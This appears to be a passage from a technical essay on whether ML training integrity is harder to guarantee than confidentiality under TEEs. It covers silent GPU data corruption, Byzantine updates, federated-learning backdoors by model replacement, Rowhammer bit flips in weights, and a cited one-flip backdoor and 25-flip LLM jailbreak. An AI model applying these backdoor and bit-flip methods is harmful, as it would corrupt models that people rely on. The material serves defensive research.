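| Laminator | A TEE | Training, behaviour during inference and statistical properties |
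| AICert | Measurements by a security chip when the machine starts | Training settings, dataset hashes and final weights |
| AIBoMGen | The company or agency that runs the training platform | Datasets, starting model, settings, software environment and outputs |

AIBoMGen avoids TEEs, partly because of their history of side-channel flaws. Users can upload data and settings but can't run their own code, and the platform hashes and signs everything. In tests, it detected unauthorized changes to every kind of recorded file and barely increased the running time. However, the prototype supports only a few fixed training procedures. The hospital would also have to trust whoever runs the platform, which defeats the purpose if that is the cloud company. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform and that the training could later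 run inside a TEE.

ExclaveFL's signed records go further in one respect by linking each operation to the next. But a poisoned run can still have a complete and accurate record. Tan and colleagues say that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors. A TEE could run a filter for suspicious data and attest that the filter ran, as Mo and colleagues suggest exploring, but the attestation would not show that it caught anything.

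### Whether bad data counts as an integrity failure

Researchers disagree about whether a TEE should address any of this. Mo and colleagues count both ends of the pipeline as part of integrity, and even include adversarial examples, in which an attacker adds carefully chosen noise to one input without changing the model.

*Game of Threads* treats conventional poisoning as a problem that TEEs already solve, because the enclave can check that it received the dataset the user supplied. That check detects only changes made after the user handed the data over. ExclaveFL and the collaborative system by Chen and colleagues also do not try to protect against bad data supplied by the data owners.

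The advantage of the narrow view is that its guarantee can be checked. A processor can establish which program ran on which files, but it cannot determine whether a patient had pneumonia. The argument for the broad view is that the hospital wants a model that finds pneumonia. An attacker will choose the easiest route, and a guarantee that does not cover that route may do little to protect a patient.

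The scheduling attack does not violate execution integrity as narrowly defined. An asynchronous program allows its threads to update the parameters in any order, including the attacker's, so the declared program can produce θ = 4.6 from its inputs. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues nevertheless call this a loss of integrity, and the hospital would surely agree. The narrow definition can cover such attacks if the declared program fixes the order of updates and the way it samples data. A harmful schedule or data order then produces a result that the program could not have given, or fails a check. No similar change to the program would turn a false label into an execution error.

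Whether integrity is harder to guarantee than confidentiality depends on how integrity is defined. If it means only execution integrity, the hospital needs a synchronous program, checked inputs and signed outputs. These techniques are established, and only the signing key has to stay secret. Confidentiality still requires the program to reveal nothing through its timing or memory accesses, so integrity looks easier to guarantee.

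If integrity covers the whole lifecycle, it also requires correct labels. A fair comparison must then define confidentiality just as broadly. Confidentiality would fail if a nurse photographed a screen, someone lost a laptop with a backup of the archive, or the released model revealed who was in its training data.

Integrity still looks harder to guarantee under this broader comparison, because the hospital can state what confidentiality requires. It can list who may read each X-ray, and differential privacy limits what the model reveals. There is no comparable measure of whether the labels are true.

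The size of the difference depends on the data. The text of public web pages was never secret, but anyone can publish a page that ends up in a language model's training set. The hospital's X-rays are secret, and few people can edit the diagnoses that label them. Someone who breaks into its archive can copy the images and change the labels, so the same access controls protect the confidentiality of the images and the integrity of the labels.

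## What a random bit error does to a training run

Unlike poisoned labels and hostile schedules, hardware errors don't require an attacker. A worn or badly made circuit sometimes returns a wrong product or sum, and if the chip doesn't signal an error, the program continues with the wrong number. Engineers call this silent data corruption. According to Meta (2025), it often comes from silicon defects and can go unnoticed for long periods.

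Random bit errors from faulty chips provide a test of premise 3, that one changed bit can break a training run. Nobody chooses which bits a faulty chip gets wrong, so these errors show what a typical wrong bit does. An attacker who can choose the bit would presumably do more damage.

### One gradient in bfloat16

Large language models do most of their training arithmetic in bfloat16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, the next eight hold an exponent *E*, and the last seven hold a fraction *M*, called the mantissa. The value is

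± 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *M*/128).

Take a gradient of 0.01. The nearest value that bfloat16 can hold has *E* = 120 and *M* = 36, which gives 1.28125/128, or about 0.01001. Its bits are 0 01111000 0100100. The effect of a single flip depends almost entirely on where it lands:

| Bit that flips | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.01007 | 0.6% larger |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.0139 | 39% larger |
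| Sign bit | −0.01 | Same size, opposite direction |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.02 | Doubled |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 5.4 × 10⁻²² | Divided by 2⁶⁴ |
| Highest exponent bit | 3.4 × 10³⁶ | Multiplied by 2¹²⁸ |

The eight exponent bits are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping a bit worth *k* from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2ᵏ, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by 2ᵏ. In this gradient the bits worth 64, 32, 16 and 8 are 1, so flipping any of them leaves a number close to zero. Of the 16 possible flips, only that of the bit worth 128 produces an enormous number.

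Other values are vulnerable to different flips. A value of 2 has an exponent of 128, or 10000000 in binary, so its top bit is safe, but flipping the next one multiplies the value by 2⁶⁴. Values from 1 up to 2 have the exponent 01111111. Flipping the top bit makes all eight bits 1, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and NaN ("not a number"), the result of meaningless operations such as 0/0. NaN is dangerous because any sum or product that includes it is also NaN.

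### Gradient clipping

Training programs usually clip gradients to limit the effect of huge ones. The program computes the gradient's norm by squaring every entry, adding the squares and taking the square root. If the norm exceeds a threshold τ, the program multiplies every entry by τ divided by the norm.

Suppose the clipping threshold τ is 1 and the gradient's norm is normally 2, so that clipping halves every entry. If a fault turns one entry into 1,000, the norm rises to just over 1,000 and clipping divides every entry by that norm. The faulty entry ends up at about 1, while the rest of the gradient has a norm of 0.002 instead of 1, so the model learns almost nothing from that batch.

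With 3.4 × 10³⁶ something stranger happens. The square is about 10⁷³, but the 32-bit numbers in which programs usually calculate the norm only go up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The norm overflows to infinity, τ/∞ is 0, and every entry of the gradient becomes 0, including the faulty one. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, observed this in practice. A gigantic error can therefore do less harm than a moderate one, because the program simply loses a batch. (If the faulty entry is itself infinite, clipping has to compute ∞ × 0, which is NaN, and the parameter is ruined.)

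The parameters still move a little in such a step, because Adam keeps a running average of past gradients and continues in that direction. In data-parallel training, the GPUs average their gradients before clipping, so one faulty GPU can waste the work of thousands for that step.

Adam also limits how far a large gradient can move a parameter. It divides the running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so the update does not grow in proportion to the gradient. With the settings that Altenbernd and colleagues used, a new gradient counts for 10% of the first average and its square for 0.1% of the second. A gradient far larger than a parameter's usual ones therefore moves that parameter by about 3.2 (0.1/√0.001) times the learning rate in the first step. The parameter keeps moving over later steps as the first average fades, for a total of roughly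 32 times the learning rate. It then hardly moves until the second average, which fades much more slowly, has also fallen.

Without gradient clipping, a corrupted gradient can overflow when Adam squares it, and Adam's running average of squared gradients then stays infinite. Adam divides by infinity at every later step, so it never updates the affected parameters again. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned clipping off, one corrupted gradient froze training.

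### Faults in matrix multiplications

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits while training language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on one GPU. Their tool changed an input just before a matrix-multiply instruction and restored it immediately afterwards, so the data in memory stayed correct and only the calculation went wrong. For the smallest model, they tried every bit position in turn over 1,000 training steps, with faults in about one step in ten.

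Although the faults recurred, only five of the 16 bits noticeably affected the final loss when flipped. Flipping the mantissa bits or the sign bit had no noticeable effect. A flipped sign set the one-parameter model back badly, but a real network computes so many values that reversing the sign of some makes little difference. Flipping the three lowest exponent bits, which changes a value by a factor of 16 at most, had no measurable effect either. Flipping the next two, which changes a value by a factor of 256 or 65,536, raised the loss, and flipping the top three produced NaN.

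Faults in the backward pass did far more damage than faults in the forward pass. An error in the forward pass distorts the predictions for one batch and may briefly make the loss jump, but the gradient usually keeps its normal size. An error in the backward pass directly corrupts the gradient and then the parameters. The gradient norm before clipping was normally about 2, but backward faults raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity. The finite values stop near 10¹⁹, as expected, because computing the norm involves squaring, and squaring much larger values would overflow a 32-bit number.

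The most useful experiment for premise 3 varied how often faults occurred. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into a high exponent bit in a sensitive part of the backward pass, and trained the 60-million-parameter model ten times at each fault rate. The final loss was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with faults at every step, 4.77 with faults at one step in ten, and 4.33 with faults at one step in 100. At one step in 1,000, which is about one faulty step in a 1,000-step run, the loss was again 4.30. A fault that lasted for nine steps in a row raised the loss only to 4.35.

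The damage from frequent faults accumulates. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, the researchers injected a fault about once every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps. The final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 for the smallest model and from 3.26 to 3.34 for the largest. A clean run reached about the same loss 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average. Altenbernd and colleagues note that these fault rates are far higher than any in real data centres.

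The researchers also tested a simple defence in which the program checks for sudden changes in the size of the parameter updates and repeats any step that looks wrong. This returned the loss to its fault-free value for all three models and slowed training by about 1%. However, they switched the faults off during the repeats, whereas a defective chip might make another mistake.

### Errors that barely change the loss

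In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that one kind of forward fault does lasting damage. They trained two models, with 135 million and 124 million parameters, and injected far more corruption than a single wrong bit. At 1% of the steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values in the output of one component. If the values are in bfloat16, about a quarter of them would have had their top exponent bit flipped.

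The lasting damage came from a model's attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The layer's output for that token is the weighted average of the values.

Suppose two tokens have values of 4 and 6 and attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the output is 4.2. A fault that turns the 6 into 10³⁰ raises the output to about 10²⁹, which anyone monitoring the run can see. A fault in the query that swaps the two weights changes the output to 5.8, which is just as wrong for the model's purposes but looks like an ordinary number.

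In the experiments, corrupted attention values caused large jumps in the loss, which mostly faded as clean training continued. Corrupted queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left some of the largest differences at the end. Xia and colleagues think the model learned from the wrong tokens and so took a different path. The same pattern appeared when they corrupted only 0.1% of the steps.

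In the backward pass, a fault's effect depended much more on the size of the gradients than on the fault's location, because small numbers tend to have more zeros in their exponents, and flipping one of those zeros to a 1 makes the number larger. A gradient of 0.000001, for example, has a 0 in the exponent bit worth 16, and flipping that bit multiplies the gradient by 65,536.

Xia and colleagues use this in their defence by multiplying the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which multiplies every gradient by the same amount. The gradient of 0.000001 becomes about 0.033, whose exponent has a 1 in that place, so the same flip now shrinks it. The program then divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before clipping and updating. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so a run without errors gives the same updates as it would without the scaling.

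The complete defence also computes all queries and keys twice and monitors the size of the signal across the layers. It was tested on models built like Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, with 813 fault events over 814 training steps. When each event corrupted ten values, the unprotected models ended with losses 0.017 and 0.023 too high, respectively. When each event corrupted 100,000 values, their training collapsed. With the defence, the loss was at most about 0.0006 too high in either case, and training slowed by 1.65% on the Llama model and 6.76% on the Qwen model.

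By itself, the signal monitor caught only 17 of 48 test events with ten corrupted values on Llama, and 7 of 48 on Qwen. Xia and colleagues also tried the defence by Altenbernd and colleagues on the same faults. It removed only part of the damage and slowed training by 11% to 12%, whereas the original paper reported a slowdown of about 1%.

### Why the two studies disagree about the forward pass

Altenbernd and colleagues called the forward pass generally robust, while Xia and colleagues found lasting damage from faults there. Much of this difference is probably due to how small an effect each study could detect. In the first, the final loss of clean runs varied by about 0.006 between random starting points. In the second, repeated clean runs from the same checkpoint ended within 0.0005 of each other. A fault that raised the loss by 0.003 would be undetectable in the first study but six times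 the noise in the second.

The faults were different too. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit position in a small part of the GPU, and only during matrix multiplications. Xia and colleagues corrupted many values at once, including queries and keys that had already been through every step before attention. The first study covered the first 1,000 steps of training, while the second started from models that had already trained for about that long.

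The results agree where both teams could make fine-grained measurements. Altenbernd and colleagues fixed all the random choices and found that faults in every part of the calculation, including the forward pass, left the model with different parameters from those of the clean run. Neither team tested which of these differences explains the most.

### Training on chips that are really faulty

Experiments that inject faults have to assume how hardware fails. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied machines that were actually faulty. A cloud company gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its tests because of silent data corruption. They paired each one with a healthy machine and ran identical training on both. Healthy machines produced identical results, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

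Three of the machines made no errors in a test of the models' main components, while the worst got 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation wrong. A few wrong values were off by factors in the trillions. But the total error in the gradient for a training step never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's norm.

When the models then trained freely from scratch, the loss curves from the faulty machines were nearly identical to those from the healthy ones, but the parameters drifted steadily apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model's parameters drifted quickly. Most of the models drifted at similar speeds, even though some machines made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error only moves training onto another path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the paths separate.

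This supports premise 5, at least for anyone who only watches the training. The loss and individual parameters looked normal, so only the comparison with a healthy machine revealed the errors. It also suggests that the errors often don't matter in practice, because the path training takes after an error may lead to an equally good model.

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on six sets of multiple-choice questions, using both healthy and faulty machines. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's model. Their answers differed from that model's no more often than those of a model fine-tuned on the same data in a different order. But on one reading-comprehension task, a faulty machine produced a model with 0% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine's model.

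That machine's loss had jumped near the end of the run. Two other machines had similar jumps mid-run and recovered. The thread-scheduling attack depended on timing in the same way. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, another study on real faulty hardware, found that the damage correlates strongly with how stable the training is to begin with.

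Real faults also occur in places that the injection studies left out. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance. The first error appeared in a matrix multiplication in only about 17% of cases. In the four GPUs studied more closely, the specialised units that multiply bfloat16 matrices worked correctly, and the errors came mainly from the general-purpose units for 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. One fault corrupted a count of tokens, and the program later crashed with a message that pointed to code that had not caused the problem.

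Another ByteDance group did find a GPU with a faulty bfloat16 matrix unit. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a different GPU that repeated one matrix multiplication hundreds of thousands of times. The correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large positive number, or infinity. So real chips do make errors as drastic as those caused by flipping an exponent bit.

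Evidence from language models suggests one random error, early or in the middle of a run, would probably not spoil the hospital's model. However, none of these studies trained a medical image classifier, and the hospital's model could be more or less fragile than a language model.

### How often large runs meet such errors

In its 2023 report on the first *Gemini* models, Google expected silent data corruption to affect training "every week or two". Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 attributed six interruptions in 54 days to it, according to Ma and colleagues. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) notes that the Llama 3 run used 16,384 GPUs. Over the 54 days, that is about 21 million GPU-hours, or one incident per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

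Lei and colleagues report the newest figures. Their detector runs alongside training and slows it by 0.86%. Over 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a loss of NaN. Meta's six incidents were all interruptions that somebody noticed, so the true number in that run may have been much higher.

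At the ByteDance rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs for 30 days would have about four incidents. If the hospital rented eight GPUs for a week, the chance of an incident would be about 1 in 1,400.

A few chips cause nearly all the errors behind these averages. Every incident that Lei and colleagues detected came from a lasting hardware fault that recurred on the same GPU, sometimes within seconds and sometimes after days. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), using data from Google's machines, estimates that about one chip in 1,000 can cause such errors. If that rate applies to the hospital's eight GPUs, there is about a 0.8% chance that at least one is defective.

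A defective chip may never spoil the hospital's run, because many defective chips fail only on particular operations and inputs. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed a fault, some GPUs produced errors every time and others once in 100 million attempts. This also makes defective chips hard to find, and the standard stress tests at ByteDance missed more than 60% of them. Testing before use is not enough, because about 40% of the faults appeared around a year after the GPU went into service.

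Checking for infinities and NaN catches few errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) analysed 600 million corrupted values from GPU programs, and only about 1% were infinite or NaN. Watching the loss isn't much better. Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the numbers in a training run by up to 10% each, and at first the loss differed by less than 5%.

### Why a TEE does not catch the errors

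Running the job inside a TEE would not have helped with most of these faults. Memory encryption and integrity checks protect a number only after the processor has computed it. If a faulty circuit returns 18 instead of 15, the chip encrypts the 18 and stores a valid check value for it. When the program reads the number back, the check passes because the number hasn't changed since it was stored.

Memory faults are a partial exception. Lei and colleagues found one GPU where a single bit of a stored value flipped between the forward and the backward pass, and the memory's error-correcting code did not detect it. A TEE that keeps a check value for each block of memory would very probably detect such a flip. Encryption without a check value could make the error worse. AES-XTS, which Intel uses for main memory, decrypts data in 16-byte units, so one flipped bit in the ciphertext would scramble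 a whole unit, which holds eight bfloat16 numbers.

Attestation doesn't reveal the problem either. A defective chip loads the same code and firmware as a healthy one, and its signature is just as valid. Including more hardware status information in the attestation report would probably not help, because Zheng and colleagues found no difference between defective and healthy GPUs in error reports, performance counters, status registers, clock speeds or temperatures.

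Signing every operation, as ExclaveFL does, would not reveal a bit error, because the exclave would sign the wrong result like any other and the auditor would see an unbroken chain of signed operations.

A training run the size of Llama 3's will very likely lack execution integrity in the strict sense, even if nobody attacks it and every TEE works as designed. Confidentiality does not have this problem, because an outsider normally learns nothing from a wrong sum. This supports the view that integrity is harder to guarantee, although most of the errors would not matter to the model's users.

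Random faults also make deliberate ones harder to identify. If the hospital repeated a training step on another machine and got a different answer, the cloud company could blame a defective chip. The hospital could ask to test that chip, but a chip that fails once in 100 million attempts would pass almost any test, and so would a healthy chip whose owner had stopped tampering with it.

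## What an attacker can do with one corrupted update

An attacker who chooses which value to change, what to change it to and when can probably do more than the experiments on random faults show.

Training shared among several workers is an obvious target for an attacker. Each worker, which may be a GPU or a hospital in a federated group, sends an update, and the system averages the updates. A worker that may send arbitrary values is called Byzantine. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that averaging cannot tolerate even one Byzantine worker.

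### Why one worker can control an average

Suppose a server combines *n* updates with any fixed weights, none of them zero:

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ.

Let U be the result the attacker wants. If the last worker sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ,

then everything else cancels and F = U. That is the whole proof.

In a plain average of ten workers' updates, each update has a weight of 0.1. If nine honest workers send 1.0 and the attacker wants an average of −5, the ten values have to add up to −50, so the attacker sends −59. The model then moves five times as far as it should, in the opposite direction.

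The proof assumes that the attacker sees the other updates first, but a decent guess works nearly as well. If the attacker guesses that the honest updates add up to 9 and they actually add up to 9.4, the average is −4.96. The server could give the attacker a weight of zero, but it would have to know which worker is the attacker.

If the hospital trains inside TEEs, the attacker first needs a way to inject the update, such as through the unencrypted links between Hopper GPUs or with the stolen session keys that *ExclaveFL* guards against.

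### Limiting the size of an update

The simplest defence is to clip each worker's update before averaging. With a limit of S = 1, −59 becomes −1 and the average is 0.8, compared with 1.0 if every worker is honest. One clipped update contributes at most S/*n* to the average, so replacing an honest update with a malicious one shifts the result by at most 2S/*n*.

Ordinary training programs clip only after averaging. Clipping turns −5 into −1, which gives the step a normal size, but the attacker still controls its direction.

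One corrupted step of normal size does little to the one-parameter model. If θ has reached the right answer of 3 and the attacker forces a gradient of −1, θ moves to 3.1 at a learning rate of 0.1. The next uncorrupted step brings it back to 3.02.

Adam lets an attacker concentrate the damage, but clipping forces a choice between moving a few parameters a lot and moving all of them a little. Suppose a model has 25 million parameters and a clipped gradient with a norm of 1. If the gradient is spread evenly, each entry is 0.0002. An attacker who controls the whole gradient could instead put 0.02 on each of 2,500 chosen parameters and zero on the rest. With the Adam settings from the fault experiments, and assuming the usual entries are about 0.0002, each chosen parameter would move by about three times the learning rate immediately and about 30 times the learning rate in total.

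### Medians and Krum

Other defences compare the updates with one another. A coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter, which is 1.0 in the ten-worker example. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Both need an honest majority, because otherwise the median may not lie between two honest values.

Even with that guarantee, an attacker can move the model the wrong way. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which have a mean of 0.1, and two malicious ones of −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which an honest worker did send, but it has the opposite sign to the honest mean.

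Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, uses only the update with the lowest score. An update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, where *f* is the number of attackers the server is meant to tolerate. In the example, with *f* = 1, the value −59 scores 7 × 60² = 25,200 and the honest values score zero.

Krum counts only near neighbours because otherwise one attacker could drag the centre of the group away with an extreme value, and an accomplice could send a value at the new centre.

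The proof for Krum assumes that there are more than 2*f* + 2 workers, that the honest workers' data come from the same distribution, and that their gradients are accurate. For ten workers, including one attacker, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the typical error in an honest gradient to be less than about 21% of the true gradient's length. Larger batches reduce this error, but the condition probably gets harder to meet late in training, when the true gradient is small.

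*Fall of Empires* shows that attackers can exploit the noise by all sending the same small vector, pointing away from the honest average. Suppose seven honest workers send −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.1, and four attackers each send −0.01. Every attacker has three identical neighbours, so its score is only 0.02, while the best honest score is 0.07. Krum therefore picks −0.01, and training moves slightly in the wrong direction. This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes far less noise in the honest gradients.

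Krum also does badly when every worker is partly wrong. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that both Krum and averaging fail a stricter test that considers each parameter separately. If ten workers each send an update with one enormous value, each in a different position, Krum can only choose one of ten bad updates. A coordinate-wise median would discard all ten errors. This pattern looks more like faulty chips than a bribed participant, but a defence may have to handle both.

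The hospital's own GPUs would draw batches from the same shuffled X-rays, so the assumption of similar data is reasonable there. It is less reasonable for hospitals with different patients, and a rule that rejects unusual updates could reject those from a hospital that treats unusual cases. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) tested median-based training on a word-prediction task without any attack, and accuracy fell from 19.3% to 16.2%.

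These defences can also conflict with confidentiality. If the hospitals mask their updates so that the server can compute only their total, the server cannot compare or clip individual updates. An enclave could unmask and check the updates, but their secrecy would then depend on the enclave again.

### Planting a backdoor with one update

An attacker who sends −59 ruins the model, which somebody will notice. The same arithmetic can install a model that seems to work normally. In the model replacement attack in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the attacker starts from the current shared model *G* and trains a version *X* that contains a backdoor. The attacker then sends

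*G* + γ(*X* − *G*),

where γ is large enough to cancel the effect of averaging. Late in training, the honest updates mostly cancel out, so the new shared model is close to *X*.

Tests of this attack used CIFAR-10 and 100 participants, ten of whom joined each round. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds when there was a striped wall behind them. After a single malicious update, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time, and accuracy on other images did not change. Poisoning the attacker's training data without scaling up the update failed to plant the backdoor in one round.

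Clipping makes this much harder. On the word-prediction task, the malicious updates had norms of 26.7 to 89.5 after the attacker had scaled them up by 80, so the attacker had to move the model by roughly 0.3 to 1.1. If a server takes a plain average of 1,000 updates and clips each one to a norm of 15, a single update can move the model by only 0.015. The attacker would therefore need roughly 22 to 75 updates in the same round. That fits the experiment, in which the attack still worked when the attacker controlled at least 50 of the 1,000 participants. A lower clipping limit or added noise could stop the attack, but both also made the model less accurate.

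*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared defences under common conditions. The attacker controlled a tenth of the clients and started after the model had converged. In the one-round attack, all of these clients sent scaled-up updates together, so the results cover more than one corrupted update. In the repeated attack, they sent subtler updates whenever the server selected them across 300 rounds. The table gives the average success rate on CIFAR-10 for a backdoor triggered by a fixed pattern.

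| Rule for combining updates | Attack in one round | Attack over 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.8% | 59.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Robust learning rate | 0.0% | 11.3% |

Trimming and clipping stopped the one-round attack but not the repeated one. Krum stopped the repeated attack but missed the one-round attack, because the scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another. On a dataset of handwritten characters, however, Krum stopped the one-round attack too. The robust learning rate, which reverses suspicious changes, had the best averages across the two attacks, although the repeated attack briefly reached 100% success against it.

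A stronger attack called IBA, which optimizes its trigger, averaged 100% success over the last 30 rounds of the repeated attack against every rule in the table except the robust learning rate. Against that rule, it averaged 60.8% and peaked at 100%. Some of that success did not come from corrupted updates. Dao and colleagues found that optimized triggers already fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything.

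### How long the backdoor lasts

Honest updates gradually overwrite a backdoor. In the 2018 experiments, the backdoor's accuracy declined after the attack, but even a fairly weak word-prediction backdoor worked for more than 20 rounds of honest training, each containing many training steps.

Backdoors lasted much longer when the attacker inserted them near convergence than early in training. Early honest updates are large and point in similar directions, and they quickly erased the backdoor, while later ones mostly cancelled each other out. Backdoors also survived better when their triggers rarely appeared in honest participants' data.

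*Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) reports that a backdoor survives longer when several attackers each send one update after the model has converged. After another 120 rounds, the backdoor still worked 99.52% of the time on handwritten digits, 79.52% on CIFAR-10 and 57.78% on traffic signs, compared with 64.64%, 70.72% and 0.95% for an older attack. The result depends heavily on the dataset, and again involves more than one corrupted update.

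Backdoors last longer when attackers keep participating. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part for 400 rounds, and the backdoor lasted for more than 1,000 rounds after they left. *DOPA* (2025) used a single malicious client that sent more than one update. The attack's success rate stayed close to 100% for 2,000 rounds under some defences, and the attack remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under a trimmed mean.

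An attacker can make a backdoor last by putting it in parameters that honest clients rarely change. Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) did this in *STAIN-FL* with a model that four clients trained to spot crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One client taught the model to treat incidents in low light as normal. When that client attacked only occasionally, the backdoor's success rate on such videos peaked at 56.7% and stayed above 25% for another 336 rounds on average. Constant attacks peaked higher, at 77.1%, but in the setting that changed the fewest parameters, their success rate fell below 25% after 53 rounds, compared with 250 for the occasional attack.

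*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement, the single-update attack, less realistic in deployed systems. It also notes that a lone client's backdoor may fade as training continues.

A backdoor fades only if training continues after it is planted. A federated participant cannot choose when the server selects it, but the administrator of a rented machine may know exactly when the hospital's run will end. The administrator could then plant the backdoor in the last step, so that no honest steps follow to weaken it.

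### Flipping bits in a finished model

After training, an attacker can change the stored weights directly. With Rowhammer, they can do this without write permission. They read one row of a memory chip very rapidly, which makes charge leak from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. The attack could flip only eight bits, in four sections of memory. But an attacker running on the same card as the victim could arrange for different weights of the victim's model to be stored where one of those bits would flip. The paper reports the most damaging result from 50 placements per model.

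The models stored their weights in FP16, a 16-bit format with five exponent bits. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536. All five models sort photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 categories.

| Model | Accuracy before | After one flip in the highest exponent bit | After one flip in a mantissa bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
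| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

Flipping one exponent bit left every model no more accurate than random guessing. On average, eight placements were enough to reduce a model's accuracy by more than 99%. The attack did not work on models with 32-bit weights, because none of the known weak bits matched the position of the highest exponent bit.

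A wrong stored weight affects every image the model classifies, and no later training corrects it. By contrast, most random faults in the previous experiments corrupted a calculation and then disappeared.

The hospital would quickly notice an accuracy of 0.08%, but a flip that planted a backdoor would be harder to spot. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle claims that one flip is sufficient to backdoor a neural network. It also cites *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues), which says that jailbreaking a large language model (making it ignore its safety training) takes no more than 25 flips.

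### Error-correcting memory and GPU TEEs

Error-correcting memory would have prevented the GPUHammer results, which the researchers obtained with it switched off. On these GPUs, it adds check bits to every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one wrong bit and detect two, but three or more wrong bits can go undetected or cause a false correction. Switching it on slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%.

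The newer attack, GPUThor, produces enough flips to get past this protection. GPUHammer produced about 16 flips per gigabyte, and the best of three attacks published in between produced 758. GPUThor produced between 72,768 and 377,552 on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs. Two flips fell within the same 16 bytes in 387 cases, and three did in two cases.

With error correction on, an A6000 still had an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each one stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues also used such errors to take control of the host computer, by corrupting the tables that determine which memory a program may use. They did not repeat the test on model weights, so silently destroying a model under error correction is plausible but undemonstrated.

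A GPU TEE should block the version of the attack in which two customers share a GPU. GPUHammer argues that NVIDIA's confidential mode gives the whole GPU to one customer's virtual machine, so an attacker's data cannot be next to the victim's in memory, but it does not test this. Researchers have produced bit flips only on a generation of GPUs without a TEE. GPUThor produced none on the newer workstation GPUs it tested, or on a server GPU with the stacked memory (HBM) that NVIDIA's H100 also uses. It did not test the H100, and a more sophisticated access pattern might still work.

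GPUHammer's accuracy results cover only finished models. During training, the effect of a bit flip would depend on where it landed. In the 16-byte setup described earlier, a flip in the 2-byte working copy of a parameter would last until the next update overwrote it from the 4-byte copy, though it could corrupt one gradient first. A flip in the 4-byte copy would carry over into later updates. If it changed 0.01 to 0.16, Adam could undo the change in about 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. If it changed 0.01 to 3.4 × 10³⁶, the calculations would probably overflow and training would fail at once.

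### Halting, degrading and steering the model

Premise 3, that one change can be enough, combines three claims.

A single change can halt training if it produces an infinite value that spreads through the parameters or a memory error that shuts down a GPU. But the hospital would notice immediately and could restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run. Threat models for TEEs also exclude denial of service, so an attacker's ability to halt training is only weak evidence that integrity is harder to guarantee than confidentiality.

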